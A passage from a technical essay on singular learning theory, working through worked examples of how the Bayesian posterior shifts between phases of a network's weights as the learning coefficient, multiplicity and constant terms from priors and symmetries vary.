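The integral of $e^{-nw^2}$ from $-\frac12$ to $\frac12$ is very nearly $\sqrt{\pi/n}$. At $n = 100$ the relative error is about one part in a million million. Box A has one such factor and box B has three:

$$Z_A = \tfrac12\,e^{-0.02n}\left(\frac{\pi}{n}\right)^{1/2}, \qquad Z_B = \tfrac12\left(\frac{\pi}{n}\right)^{3/2}.$$

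Minus the logarithms are the two local free energies:

$$F_A = 0.02n + \tfrac12\log n - \tfrac12\log\pi + \log 2, \qquad F_B = \tfrac32\log n - \tfrac32\log\pi + \log 2.$$

The $\log 2$ is minus the logarithm of the prior mass. In the convention of Chen and colleagues it would stand outside the local free energy. It is the same for both boxes, so it cancels in the odds:

$$\frac{P_B}{P_A} = e^{0.02n}\cdot\frac{\pi}{n}.$$

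The last column of the table shows the probability of B if we drop the factor $\pi$ and keep only the two leading terms.

| $n$ | $F_A$ | $F_B$ | $F_n$ | Probability of B | From the leading terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.08 | 4.84 | 2.92 | 15% | 5% |
| 100 | 4.42 | 5.88 | 4.21 | 19% | 7% |
| 210 | 6.99 | 7.00 | 6.30 | 50% | 24% |
| 282 | 8.58 | 7.44 | 7.16 | 76% | 50% |
| 400 | 11.12 | 7.96 | 7.92 | 96% | 88% |

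At $n = 100$ most of the posterior is in box A, although every weight vector there has a loss of at least 0.02 and box B contains an exact solution. Near-exact solutions are rare in box B because all three of its weights must be close to the right values.

The exact switch comes near $n = 210$, whereas the two leading terms alone put it at about 282. The difference comes entirely from the constant factor $\pi$ in the Gaussian integrals. In this range each additional data point raises the log-odds in favour of B by about 0.016, so including $\log\pi \approx 1.14$ moves the switch about 72 data points earlier.

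The posterior also moves gradually in this example, although writers on the subject often say that it "jumps" at a critical sample size. The probability of B rises from 15 per cent at $n = 50$ to 95 per cent at about $n = 388$, so the change takes about 338 samples, compared with the 50 before it.

### More than two phases

The rule has a geometric form that helps when there are several phases. Dividing by $n$, we look for the phase with the smallest value of

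$$L_k + \lambda_k\,\frac{\log n}{n}.$$

We can plot each phase as a point, with $\lambda$ on the horizontal axis and loss on the vertical. For a given $n$, a straight line of slope $-(\log n)/n$ rising from below touches the leading phase first. As $n$ grows, the line flattens and the point of contact moves to phases with lower loss and larger $\lambda$.

Suppose we add a third phase C with $\lambda = 1$ to the two boxes. The line from A to B passes through a loss of 0.01 at $\lambda = 1$. If C has a loss of 0.005, it is below the line, and by the two leading terms it has the lowest free energy from about $n = 171$ to about $n = 647$. If C has a loss of 0.012, it is above the line and never has the lowest free energy, even though it fits better than A and has a smaller coefficient than B, because B's free energy is already lower than both by the time C's falls below A's.

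Chen and colleagues derive the corresponding condition for a sequence of switches. If the constant terms do not change, each switch must have a shallower slope in this plane than the one before. They also distinguish a change in which phase has the most posterior mass from a swap between two lower-ranked phases. In the second case, a third phase has more posterior mass than either, so the swap may have little effect on the posterior as a whole.

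### Free energy and prediction error

The phase with the most posterior mass need not be the phase that predicts best. Watanabe derives the expected error of the next prediction from the free energy. It is the expected increase in free energy when one more data point arrives, minus the entropy of the true distribution. Within a phase, one more data point raises $\lambda_k\log n$ by about $\lambda_k/n$. If we measure $L_k$ from the entropy, the expected error of predictions made from phase $k$ alone is therefore approximately

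$$L_k + \frac{\lambda_k}{n}.$$

The free energy per data point is $L_k + \lambda_k(\log n)/n$, apart from smaller terms. Both expressions add a misfit term and a complexity term, but the complexity term is $\log n$ times as large in the free energy.

The errors are $0.02 + 0.5/n$ for box A and $1.5/n$ for box B. They are equal at $n = 50$, and beyond that B predicts better. At $n = 100$ the errors are 0.025 for A and 0.015 for B, but A still has 81 per cent of the posterior. In this noise-free calculation, the error of the whole posterior is close to the average of the two errors weighted by each box's share of the posterior, or about 0.023. By $n = 400$ most of the posterior mass has moved to B, and the error of the whole posterior has fallen to about 0.0045, close to B's 0.0038.

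B's posterior probability is also lowest at $n = 50$, because the difference $F_B - F_A$ grows while A predicts better and shrinks once B does. The probability starts at 50 per cent, set by the prior alone, and falls to 15 per cent at $n = 50$, where B's free energy exceeds A's by 1.77 units. The difference takes another 160 data points to return to zero.

Watanabe writes in *Phase Transition in Machine Learning* that the posterior minimises the free energy, not the generalisation error, and that this "is not a paradox." The free energy adds up all the prediction losses so far, so the phase with the lowest total can still have a higher expected loss on the next data point than another phase.

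van Erven and colleagues show how long the delay can be with real data. They compared two models that predict the text of Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray* one character at a time. One model uses only the previous character, and the other uses the previous two. The simpler model predicted better for about the first 100,000 characters and built up a lead of about 40,000 bits. The richer model predicted better after that, but the Bayesian average of the two did not begin to behave like it until about character 310,000, when the totals were equal. These are separate models rather than phases of one network, and the authors describe both as very crude. But the arithmetic of accumulated loss is the same.

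Their remedy is a prior over sequences of models, which allows the best predictor to change as data accumulate. The combined predictor then switches to the richer model almost as soon as that model predicts better. One could also put a prior over sequences of phases, but the result would no longer be the ordinary posterior over the network's weights.

Whether the delay is a defect depends on the goal. If one of the candidate models is true, selection by free energy usually finds it eventually, while criteria that aim at the next prediction, such as Akaike's information criterion (AIC) and leave-one-out cross-validation, often do not. When the models can only approximate the truth, those criteria often predict better. Watanabe also warns that switches between phases make it hard to tell whether learning has gone wrong.

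### An asymptotic formula at finite n

One objection to the selection rule is that it comes from a theorem about the limit as $n$ goes to infinity but seems to apply that theorem at finite $n$, where the theorem gives no guarantee. For any fixed gap in loss, $n$ times the gap eventually exceeds any multiple of $\log n$, so in the limit the posterior always concentrates on the phase with the lowest loss. Fit and complexity therefore trade off only at finite $n$.

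The reply is that two different sample sizes are involved. One is the size at which the formula becomes accurate within each phase, which depends on the shape of the loss inside that phase. The other is the size at which the phases switch, which depends on the loss gap between them. Nothing forces these to be similar. In the two boxes, the Gaussian integrals are accurate to within a fraction of a per cent by $n = 20$, long before the switch at 210. We can push the switch later by shrinking the gap, without changing anything else in either box:

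| Loss gap | Switch by the two leading terms | Exact switch | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 282 | 210 | 1.34 |
| 0.002 | 4,170 | 3,510 | 1.19 |
| 0.0002 | 54,500 | 48,200 | 1.13 |

The relative error in the predicted switch shrinks slowly, roughly in proportion to $1/\log n$, but the error in the odds does not shrink. At the sample size where the leading terms predict a tie, the exact odds are $\pi$ to 1 in favour of B in every row, so B has 76 per cent of the posterior. The rule is better at locating a switch on a logarithmic scale than at giving the posterior probabilities near it.

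The trade-off can also survive in the limit if the gap shrinks as $n$ grows. Let the gap be $c(\log n)/n$ for some constant $c$. Then $e^{n \times \text{gap}}$ equals $n^c$, and the odds in favour of B become

$$C\,n^{\,c-(\lambda_B-\lambda_A)}.$$

The posterior concentrates on B if $c$ is larger than the difference in learning coefficients, and on A if it is smaller. So complexity can determine which region the posterior favors at arbitrarily large $n$, provided the loss gap is of order $(\log n)/n$.

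This argument answers the claim that the rule must be meaningless, but it leaves much unproved. Watanabe's theorem applies to a fixed model, prior and true distribution, whereas a gap that shrinks with $n$ requires a sequence of such problems. The argument works only if the remainders stay bounded along that sequence. They stay bounded in the boxes because the gap there is a number added to the loss. In a network, changing the true function to narrow the gap will usually also change the shape of the loss around the critical sets.

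The theorem also gives no sample size beyond which the formula is accurate for a particular network. For example, adding $0.001w_2^2$ to box A's loss gives the second weight a very slight effect and raises A's learning coefficient from 1/2 to 1. The switch predicted by the two leading terms then moves from 282 to about 120, but the exact switch barely moves, from 210 to 209, because the extra term has almost no effect on the posterior at that sample size. With $\lambda = 1$, the formula for box A only becomes accurate around $n = 10{,}000$, when A has practically no posterior mass left.

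So the learning coefficient that matters at a switch may differ from the one the theorem defines. Sometimes the two sample sizes cannot be separated even in principle. In the deep linear network $abx$ with target $sx$, the approximation of the loss by $a^2b^2$ fails once $n$ is of order $1/s^2$, which is roughly when the excess loss from ignoring the target becomes detectable. Making $s$ smaller increases both sample sizes by the same factor, so there is no range of $n$ in which the formula for that phase is accurate and neither phase clearly dominates the posterior.

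## Prior mass, symmetric copies and other constant terms

The selection rule leaves out the constant term, which moved the switch from 282 to 210 in the two boxes. Constants can be far larger in a network, where they come from the prior, the shape of the loss near the critical set, and the symmetries of the architecture.

### What the constant term contains

Suppose that phase $k$ consists of $M_k$ symmetric copies. Around one copy, the weights with excess loss below $\varepsilon$ fill an ordinary volume, not yet weighted by the prior, of about $g_k\,\varepsilon^{\lambda_k}(\log\frac1\varepsilon)^{m_k-1}$. If the prior density is close to a single value $\varphi_k$ over the part of the critical set that matters, the phase's share of the marginal likelihood is, without sampling noise,

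$$Z_k \approx M_k\,\varphi_k\,G_k\;e^{-nL_k}\,n^{-\lambda_k}(\log n)^{m_k-1}, \qquad G_k = \Gamma(\lambda_k+1)\,g_k,$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. Minus the logarithm of the first three factors is the constant term:

$$c_k = -\log\varphi_k - \log G_k - \log M_k.$$

The local volume factor $G_k$ reflects differences in steepness that do not change $\lambda$. With one weight, $G_k$ is $\sqrt\pi$ for excess loss $w^2$ and $\sqrt\pi/10$ for $100w^2$. The smaller factor adds $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ to the local free energy at every large $n$.

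The prior mass $V_k$ does not appear in this formula. Chen and colleagues rescale the prior, which makes the density at the critical set $\varphi_k/V_k$, but their separate term $-\log V_k$ cancels the $V_k$. Prior mass and density were interchangeable in the two boxes because both were unit cubes with a uniform prior. If box B were two units wide in every direction and still held half of the prior mass, its density would fall to an eighth of its previous value, its free energy would rise by $\log 8 \approx 2.1$, and the switch would move from 210 to about 338. The added weights all have high loss, so they take up prior mass but contribute almost nothing to the integral.

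Before any data arrive, prior mass determines which phase is preferred, because at $n = 0$ a phase with prior mass $V_k$ has local free energy exactly $-\log V_k$. As $n$ grows, the posterior within a phase contracts towards the critical set, and the prior elsewhere in the phase stops mattering.

It is also easy to count the copies twice. The prior mass of a phase already includes all its copies, so if we start from $-\log V_k$ and average the likelihood over the rescaled prior, we should not also subtract $\log M_k$. Extra copies raise a phase's posterior probability only if they add prior mass, so dividing a fixed mass among 24 identical copies has no effect.

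### How far a constant moves the switch

Write $\Delta L$, $\Delta\lambda$ and $\Delta c$ for B's values minus A's, where B has the lower loss and the larger learning coefficient. If the log log terms are equal or small enough to ignore, the two free energies are equal when

$$n\,\Delta L + \Delta\lambda\,\log n + \Delta c = 0.$$

Differentiating gives the effect of a small change in the constant on the critical sample size:

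$$\frac{dn}{d(\Delta c)} = \frac{1}{|\Delta L| - \Delta\lambda/n}.$$

In the two boxes this is about 66 data points per nat (the unit of a natural logarithm) at $n = 210$, and it falls towards $1/|\Delta L| = 50$ as $n$ grows. Changing the prior from 50:50 to 99:1 in favour of A adds $\log 99 \approx 4.6$ nats to $\Delta c$ and delays the switch from about 210 data points to about 481. For one switch in the toy model of superposition, from a type of square to the pentagon, Chen and colleagues calculate that the constants cause a delay from 327 data points to 380.

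When the loss gap is smaller, the same constant delays the switch by more data points but by a smaller factor. With a gap of 0.002, the 99:1 prior moves the switch from 3,510 to about 6,080 data points, a factor of 1.7, compared with 2.3 for a gap of 0.02.

A constant in B's favour can remove the switch. With equal priors, $F_B - F_A$ peaks at 1.77 nats, at $n = \Delta\lambda/|\Delta L| = 50$, so with any larger constant in B's favour, the posterior favours B at every sample size. If B has several copies, each a unit cube with the same prior density as A, six are enough, since $\log 6 \approx 1.79$. With 24 copies, the odds in favour of B never fall below about 4 to 1.

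| Change to the two boxes | $\Delta c$ | Which box leads |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.14 | A until about 210, then B |
| Prior 99:1 in favour of A | 3.45 | A until about 481, then B |
| B twice as wide, same prior mass | 0.93 | A until about 338, then B |
| Five copies of B | −2.75 | B, then A from about 27 to 84, then B |
| 24 copies of B | −4.32 | B throughout |

The first three rows leave out the smallest sample sizes, where the Gaussian approximation fails. With five copies, B starts with five-sixths of the prior mass, falls behind A after a few dozen data points because A is simpler, and overtakes it again once A's misfit has accumulated. The equation has two solutions in that case, and the approximation is accurate at both. A's share never exceeds 54 per cent.

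### The cost of large weights under a Gaussian prior

The usual prior for a network makes the weights independent, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Its density gives

$$-\log\varphi(w) = \frac{\|w\|^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac d2\log(2\pi\sigma^2),$$

so a phase pays for the squared length of its weight vector. With $\sigma = 1$, a solution that needs ten weights of size 3 costs 40 nats more than one that needs ten weights of size 1. If the first solution also fits better by 0.02 per data point, the extra cost delays its lead by at least 2,000 data points.

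The second term is the same for every phase, but it does not simply drop out, because $\sigma$ also affects the volume factor. Suppose that near the critical set the excess loss is $\frac12\sum_i h_i(w_i-w_i^*)^2$ over $r$ of the weights, and that the other $d - r$ have no effect on it. The prior integrates to one over each unconstrained weight. Each constrained weight contributes a Gaussian integral $\sqrt{2\pi/(nh_i)}$ times the prior density at $w_i^*$. Multiplying these together gives

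$$F \approx nL + \frac r2\log n + \sum_{i=1}^r\frac{(w_i^*)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac12\sum_{i=1}^r\log(\sigma^2h_i).$$

The factors of $2\pi$ have cancelled, but $\sigma$ has not. Since $\lambda = r/2$ here, widening the prior adds $2\lambda\log\sigma$, which is equivalent to replacing $n$ with $n\sigma^2$ in the complexity penalty. So a wide prior reduces the penalty on large weights but increases the penalty for each constrained weight.

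Chen and colleagues say the constant terms are poorly understood and assume that the leading contribution comes from the prior. With $\sigma = 1$, they use $\frac12\|w^*\|^2$ as the constant for each polygon. This leaves out the curvatures $h_i$, any limits on how far the unconstrained weights can move, the log log term, the random remainder and the number of copies. Copies make little difference to their main comparison. A pentagon has 144 separate arrangements of the six weight vectors and a hexagon has 120, which changes the difference in constant terms by 0.18 nats. The curvatures could matter more, because a fourfold difference in curvature changes the constant term by 0.69 nats for every constrained weight.

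### Counting copies in a network

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues the transformations of the weights that leave a network's function unchanged. One swaps two hidden units along with all their incoming and outgoing weights. Another reverses the sign of all weights into and out of a tanh unit, which leaves the function unchanged because $\tanh(-x) = -\tanh(x)$. A layer of $h$ tanh units has $h!$ orderings and $2^h$ choices of sign, so a solution that uses every unit differently has $h!\,2^h$ copies.

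*Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023) extends a 1992 theorem of Sussmann to networks with several outputs. If a network has one hidden layer and no smaller network computes the same function, then exchanges and sign changes account for every weight vector of that size that computes it. In deeper networks, the numbers of orderings in each hidden layer multiply. *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (2019) counts $(h!)^k - 1$ equivalent partners, from permutations alone, for any global minimum of a network with $k$ hidden layers of $h$ units.

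| Tanh units in one layer | $\log h!$ | $\log 2^h$ | Total in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 15.1 | 6.9 | 22.0 |
| 1,000 | 5,912 | 693 | 6,605 |

These numbers don't depend on $n$, but they do depend on the width of the network. Since $\log h!$ is roughly $h(\log h - 1)$, each unit in a layer of 1,000 gains about 5.9 nats from the orderings. For a unit with two weights, both constrained, the complexity penalty is $\log n$, or 9.2 nats at $n = 10{,}000$. A rule that drops the constant would therefore omit a term more than half as large as the penalty.

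The number of copies often cancels in the odds between two phases, because two phases in which all $h$ units differ have the same number of copies. The numbers differ when some permutations of the units map a phase onto itself. In a four-unit network, for example, every permutation preserves the set of weights where all four units are switched off, so there is only one copy of it, while a solution with four different units has 24 permuted copies, as many as we gave box B.

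The rule also assumes that the prior treats the copies equally. An independent Gaussian prior does, because neither permutations nor sign flips change the length of the weight vector. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number also leaves the network's function unchanged. This symmetry produces a continuous curve of equivalent weights, and the Gaussian density varies along it. Zhao and colleagues describe a larger continuous family in the attention layers of transformers, where an invertible matrix can act on the query weights if a compensating matrix acts on the key weights. Such continuous symmetries add flat directions, so they affect $\lambda$ and the volume factor, and there are no separate copies to count.

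### When copies join

Counting copies fails for phases that leave some units unused, which is where it would make the most difference. In *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) start from a network just wide enough to reach zero loss, whose solutions are isolated points related by permutation. They prove that adding one unit to each layer joins these points into one connected set. The set consists of 12 flat pieces when three units represent a function that needs only two, and 60 when four units represent a function that needs three. In 24 of those 60, a unit has zero outgoing weight, and in the other 36, two units have the same incoming weights.

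The symmetric copies of a solution can be connected, as in the two-unit network $a_1\tanh(b_1x) + a_2\tanh(b_2x)$ with target $\tanh(x)$. When $a_1 = b_1 = 1$ and $a_2 = 0$, the first unit computes the target and $b_2$ has no effect, so we can move $b_2$ to 1. The two units then compute the same function, so we can lower $a_1$ to 0 while raising $a_2$ to 1, keeping their sum at 1, without changing the output. The second unit now computes the target alone. Moving $b_2$ to −1 instead leads to a solution with reversed signs. The four copies, from two choices of unit and two of sign, therefore belong to one connected critical set.

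The joins also change the learning coefficient. At a typical point where the second unit is off, the loss is quadratic in $a_1$, $b_1$ and $a_2$ and flat in $b_2$, so the coefficient is 3/2. On the stretch where both units contribute to the output, say with $a_1 = a_2 = \frac12$, we can raise $b_1$ and lower $b_2$ by the same small amount $u$. The first-order effects cancel, so the output changes by order $u^2$ and the excess loss is of order $u^4$. That direction contributes 1/4 instead of 1/2, which makes the coefficient 5/4. Multiplying the contribution of one "copy" by four would therefore give the wrong power of $n$ as well as the wrong constant. As $n$ grows, the posterior within this phase moves away from weights where one unit is off and towards weights where the two units duplicate each other.

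At moderate $n$, the idle stretches may still contain much of the mass, in which case the number of arrangements is a fair guide to their total. But the correct procedure is to treat the connected set as one phase with $M = 1$ and integrate over all of it.

### Priors that change the learning coefficient

A low prior density at the critical set adds a constant to the local free energy. A density of 0.001 rather than 1 adds 6.9 nats at every large $n$. If the density is exactly zero there, $-\log\varphi_k$ is infinite, and we have to separate the constant from the $\lambda\log n$ term again. For example, if a single weight has excess loss $w^2$ and prior density $|w|$ between −1 and 1, the interval $|w| \le \varepsilon^{1/2}$ has prior probability $\varepsilon$, so $\lambda$ is 1, twice its value under a uniform prior.

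Jeffreys' prior behaves this way in networks. Its density is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, so it is zero wherever a smaller network could compute the same function. For the single unit $a\tanh(bx)$, the density near the origin is proportional to $|a|\,|b|^3$. If the true function is zero, the excess loss there is proportional to $a^2b^2$. A uniform prior then gives $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$, while Jeffreys' prior gives $\lambda = 1$ and $m = 1$, as in a regular model with two weights.

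Under Jeffreys' prior, $\lambda \ge d/2$ when the model contains the truth, and Watanabe proved that networks with one hidden layer have $\lambda = d/2$ and $m = 1$. A smaller network inside the larger one therefore loses its advantage in the $\log n$ term under this prior. His theorem does not cover phases that misfit the truth, though the prior density vanishes at smaller networks whether or not they fit.

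Watanabe concluded that Jeffreys' prior may help identify the true model among several separate ones, and that a positive prior gives better predictions. In a later review, he adds that we cannot derive a prior from knowledge about the weights, because individual weights in a singular model have no fixed meaning. He recommends treating the prior as part of the model and tuning it by cross-validation or the free energy.

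Such tuning can change which phase the posterior favours. A mixture model adds up several simple distributions in proportions that sum to one, usually with a Dirichlet prior on the proportions. If $a$ is the proportion of a component the truth does not need, the prior density near $a = 0$ varies as $a^{\alpha-1}$, where $\alpha$ is a setting of the prior. When the excess loss rises as $a^2$, switching the component off contributes $\alpha/2$ to the learning coefficient. If $\alpha$ is large enough, keeping the component and making it duplicate another can give a smaller learning coefficient than switching it off. Watanabe notes that the posterior changes phase as $\alpha$ varies, and that the regions it favours on either side of the change can be far apart.

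### Measuring local volume

Nobody can calculate the constant term for networks of realistic size, but researchers can estimate how much prior probability lies near a trained network. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) use the Gaussian distribution that initialises the weights as the prior. They move away from the trained weights in random directions and measure how far they can go before the network's outputs diverge from the original by more than a set tolerance, usually 0.01 nats. Some weights, such as those attached to pixels that are always blank, have no effect on the outputs, so the region within this tolerance has infinite ordinary volume, but its probability under the Gaussian is finite.

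For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate a probability of about one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$, which is 830 million nats, or about 27 for each of the model's 31 million weights. The estimated volume scales roughly as the tolerance to the power $d/2$, so a tolerance a hundred times smaller would add about 71 million nats, less than a tenth of the total. Most of the 830 million therefore comes from the constant term. Symmetric copies would hardly change it, since six layers of 1,000 interchangeable units would contribute about 35,000 nats.

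The absolute volume estimate is unreliable because random directions usually miss the few long, flat ones that contain most of the volume, which makes a typical estimate far too small. Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by sampling flatter directions more often, but they do not know how close their estimate is to the true volume. The exponent $d/2$ is higher than the learning coefficients others have estimated for networks. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the cause is either the Gaussian prior, which cuts off flat directions, or their choice to measure divergence from the trained network instead of loss. Their neighbourhood surrounds one network and may not cover a whole phase.

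Comparisons between networks are more informative. Scherlis and Belrose trained one image classifier with 3.4 million weights normally, and trained another to fit the same data while doing badly on a separate "poison" set. Both reached low training loss, but the poisoned network generalised worse and ended with the smaller local volume. If the volumes around the two solutions reflect the phases they belong to, a Bayesian posterior would favour the solution that generalises better, even with equal training loss. For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the other network's at around 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network began to overfit.

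## Phases that fit equally well: the learning coefficient, then the multiplicity

Two phases of one network can reproduce the same distribution with quite different weights. Their best weights then give every data set the same probability, so the $nL_n$ terms in the two local free energies cancel exactly, whatever the sample. (Phases can also have equal loss and represent different distributions, in which case sampling noise separates them.) The log-odds for phase B over phase A are then

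$$\log\frac{P_B}{P_A} = (\lambda_A-\lambda_B)\log n + (m_B-m_A)\log\log n + (c_A-c_B),$$

where the constants $c$ now include the random remainders. If the learning coefficients differ, the $\log n$ term eventually outweighs the rest, and the odds grow as a power of $n$. If they are equal, the phase with the larger multiplicity gains, but only as a power of $\log n$. Graziani ranks pairs $(\lambda, m)$ in the same order, smaller $\lambda$ first and then larger $m$.

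If the phases have the same learning coefficient and multiplicity, only the constant-order terms of their free energies can differ. The posterior then stays divided between the phases at every sample size. Those terms stay random as $n$ grows, so the odds generally differ from one data set to another even when $n$ is very large. Symmetric copies are an exception, since their odds are even for every data set if the prior treats them equally.

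### When the learning coefficients differ

Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, works through a case from economics. A worker wants to explain a disappointing career by her ability $q$ and her circumstances $c$, both between 0 and 1. Her model predicts two measurements with means $q(c-d)$ and $q(q-c)$, where $d$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1, and both true means are zero. The excess loss is

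$$K = \tfrac12 q^2\left[(c-d)^2+(q-c)^2\right].$$

It is zero on the line $q = 0$, where she has no ability and her circumstances make no difference, and at the single point $q = c = d$, where she has some ability but her circumstances cancel it out. Only $q$ must be exact on the line, so $\lambda = 1/2$ there, while both parameters must be exact at the point, which gives $\lambda = 1$. The odds for the line therefore grow as $\sqrt n$, and the worker ends up blaming herself, although the other explanation fits just as well.

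If we include the constants for $d = 1/2$ and a uniform prior, and ignore sampling noise, the odds for the line approach $0.095\sqrt n$, which is about 10 to 1 at $n = 10{,}000$ and 95 to 1 at a million. The factor is small because a constant term favours the point. Below about $n = 110$ the formula gives the point better odds, but the two regions still overlap at that size, so the comparison means little there.

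Jin calls such sets of best-fitting parameters narratives, and relates their learning coefficients to the number of coincidences they require and to how exactly each coincidence must hold. A coincidence contributes $1/2$ if the loss rises as the square of the deviation from it, and $1/6$ if the loss rises as the sixth power. Two sixth-power coincidences therefore give $\lambda = 1/3$, and the posterior favors them over a single quadratic one. Levine similarly says that in the slogan that learning prefers simpler solutions, "simpler" has to mean a smaller learning coefficient, not fewer parameters.

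Jin's theorem holds for every smooth positive prior, because the prior affects only the constant. But when the odds in favor of the line grow as $\sqrt n$, making the prior density at the point ten times as high multiplies the number of data points required to reach the same odds by a hundred.

### Normal crossings

To define the multiplicity, we need the change of coordinates that Hironaka's theorem guarantees. Near each point of the optimal set, Watanabe writes the excess loss in the new coordinates $u_1, \dots, u_d$ as

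$$K = u_1^{2k_1}u_2^{2k_2}\cdots u_d^{2k_d},$$

and the prior density, multiplied by the factor by which the change of coordinates stretches volume, as

$$b(u)\,|u_1|^{h_1}|u_2|^{h_2}\cdots|u_d|^{h_d},$$

with $b(u)$ positive. The exponents are whole numbers, and some may be zero. This form is a normal crossing, because the zero set of $K$ now consists of coordinate planes that cross one another.

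Each coordinate has a ratio $(h_j+1)/(2k_j)$, which counts as infinite if $k_j = 0$. This ratio is the volume exponent for that coordinate alone: under a density $|u_j|^{h_j}$, the volume where $u_j^{2k_j} \le \varepsilon$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{(h_j+1)/(2k_j)}$. The learning coefficient $\lambda$ is the smallest ratio, and the multiplicity $m$ is the number of coordinates that attain it. *Watanabe's Learning Coefficients in Item Response Theory* (Suzuki, Ikejiri and Kurumadani, 2026) defines both numbers at each optimal point. For a whole region, it uses the smallest $\lambda$ among these points, and the largest $m$ among the points with that $\lambda$.

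Four losses in two weights show how the count works, each with a uniform prior around the origin.

- $x^2+y^2$ is a sum, so it needs a change of coordinates. Setting $x = u$ and $y = uv$ gives $u^2(1+v^2)$, and areas stretch by a factor of $|u|$. The factor $1+v^2$ is never zero and has no effect on the exponents. The ratio for $u$ is $2/2$, so $\lambda = 1$ and $m = 1$.
- $x^2y^2$ is already a product. Both ratios are $1/2$, so $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$.
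- $x^2y^4$ has ratios $1/2$ and $1/4$. Only $y$ attains the minimum, so $\lambda = 1/4$ and $m = 1$.
- $x^2y^2(x+y)^2$ is zero on three lines through the origin. The same substitution as in the sum gives a factor $u^6$, with ratio $2/6$, while each line alone has ratio $1/2$. So $\lambda = 1/3$ and $m = 1$.

The third line in the last case lowers the learning coefficient but does not raise the multiplicity to 3. *Classification of real hyperplane singularities by real log canonical thresholds* (2024) derives general formulas for both numbers when the zero set is made of hyperplanes.

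A multiplicity above 1 therefore requires an exact tie between exponents, and small changes to a network can break that tie. For a single tanh unit and a zero target, the excess loss near the origin is proportional to $a^2b^2$, so $m = 2$. Graziani considers a unit with activation $z^r$, where $r \ge 2$, so the network computes $ba^rx^r$. The incoming weight $a$ has the ratio $1/(2r)$ and the outgoing weight $b$ has $1/2$, which gives $\lambda = 1/(2r)$ and $m = 1$. Graziani also proves that a function in a polynomial network has $m = 1$ if, at every setting of the weights that computes the function exactly, the only weight changes with no first-order effect on it are those produced by the network's symmetries.

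The Fisher information matrix does not reveal the multiplicity, as the model that Suzuki and colleagues study makes clear. It predicts answers to test items from $a(\theta_i - b)$, where $\theta_i$ is the ability of person $i$, $b$ is the difficulty of the item and $a$ is how sharply the item separates able from less able people. Suppose there is one item, and everyone has a 50 per cent chance of answering it correctly. Near the point where all these parameters are zero, the excess loss is proportional to

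$$a^2\sum_i(\theta_i-b)^2.$$

The model fixes the first person's ability at zero. With one person, the loss is proportional to $a^2b^2$, and $m = 2$. With two or more people, the sum has a ratio of at least 1, so $a$ alone attains the minimum and $m = 1$. In both cases, every entry of the Fisher information matrix at that point is zero.

### A cross and a line

We now compare two phases that differ only in multiplicity. Each is a unit square, with $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1 and the same uniform prior density. In the line phase the excess loss is $x^2$, so $y$ has no effect. In the cross phase it is $x^2y^2$, which is zero along two edges that meet at a corner. Both have $\lambda = 1/2$.

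For the cross, let $p = xy$. If $x$ and $y$ are uniform, the probability density of $p$ is $\log(1/p)$, and the double integral reduces to a single one:

$$\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 e^{-nx^2y^2}\,dx\,dy = \int_0^1 e^{-np^2}\log\frac1p\,dp \approx \frac{\sqrt\pi}{4}\,n^{-1/2}\left(\log n + 1.96\right).$$

The number 1.96 is Euler's constant plus $2\log 2$. For large $n$, the leading behaviour is $(\sqrt\pi/4)\,n^{-1/2}\log n$. The corresponding integral for the line is $(\sqrt\pi/2)\,n^{-1/2}$, so the odds in favour of the cross are

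$$\tfrac12\log n + 0.98.$$

The logarithm comes from the shape of the region of near-optimal weights. At a tolerance of 0.0001, this region in the line phase is a strip of width 0.01 along one edge, with area 0.01. In the cross phase it is the set where $xy \le 0.01$, with area 0.056. Two strips of constant width 0.01 would account for only 0.02. The rest comes from each strip widening towards the corner, from 0.01 at the far end of an edge to 0.1 at a distance of 0.1 from the corner.

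Along one edge, the stretch between distances 0.1 and 1 has area 0.023. The stretch between 0.01 and 0.1 is a tenth as long and ten times as wide, so it has the same area. Each factor of ten in distance contributes the same area, and a tighter tolerance adds more of these factors. Their number grows as the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$, which gives the $\log\frac1\varepsilon$ in the volume formula.

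The table gives the odds, the odds from the $\log\log n$ term alone, and the share of the cross's posterior mass in the corner square where both weights are below 0.1. That square has 1 per cent of the cross's prior mass.

| $n$ | Odds for the cross | From the $\log\log n$ term alone | Share near the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 4.4 | 6.9 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 5.6 | 9.2 | 18% |
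| 1,000,000 | 7.9 | 13.8 | 42% |
| $10^{12}$ | 14.8 | 27.6 | 69% |

The odds less than double as $n$ grows from a thousand data points to a million, whereas a difference of $1/2$ in $\lambda$ would multiply them by about 32. Modest constants can therefore outweigh a difference in multiplicity at any realistic sample size. If the prior density on the line were ten times as high, the odds would not be even until about $n = 68$ million. If it were a hundred times as high, they would not be even until about $n = 10^{86}$.

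The last column shows that the posterior also concentrates slowly inside the cross phase. The corner is the only point there with $m = 2$, so in the limit all of the phase's mass gathers around it. But the small square reaches half of that mass only at about 14 million data points, and 90 per cent at around $10^{39}$. In an extension of the main theorem, Jin finds that the posterior can distinguish narratives with equal learning coefficients, though without a rate of convergence.

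### How the multiplicity distorts estimates of λ

The slow convergence also affects measurements of the learning coefficient. A common method draws weights from a posterior restricted to the neighbourhood of one solution, and multiplies their average excess loss by $n$. Without sampling noise, this product is the slope of the local free energy against $\log n$. By the large-sample formula, the slope is approximately

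$$\lambda - \frac{m-1}{\log n},$$

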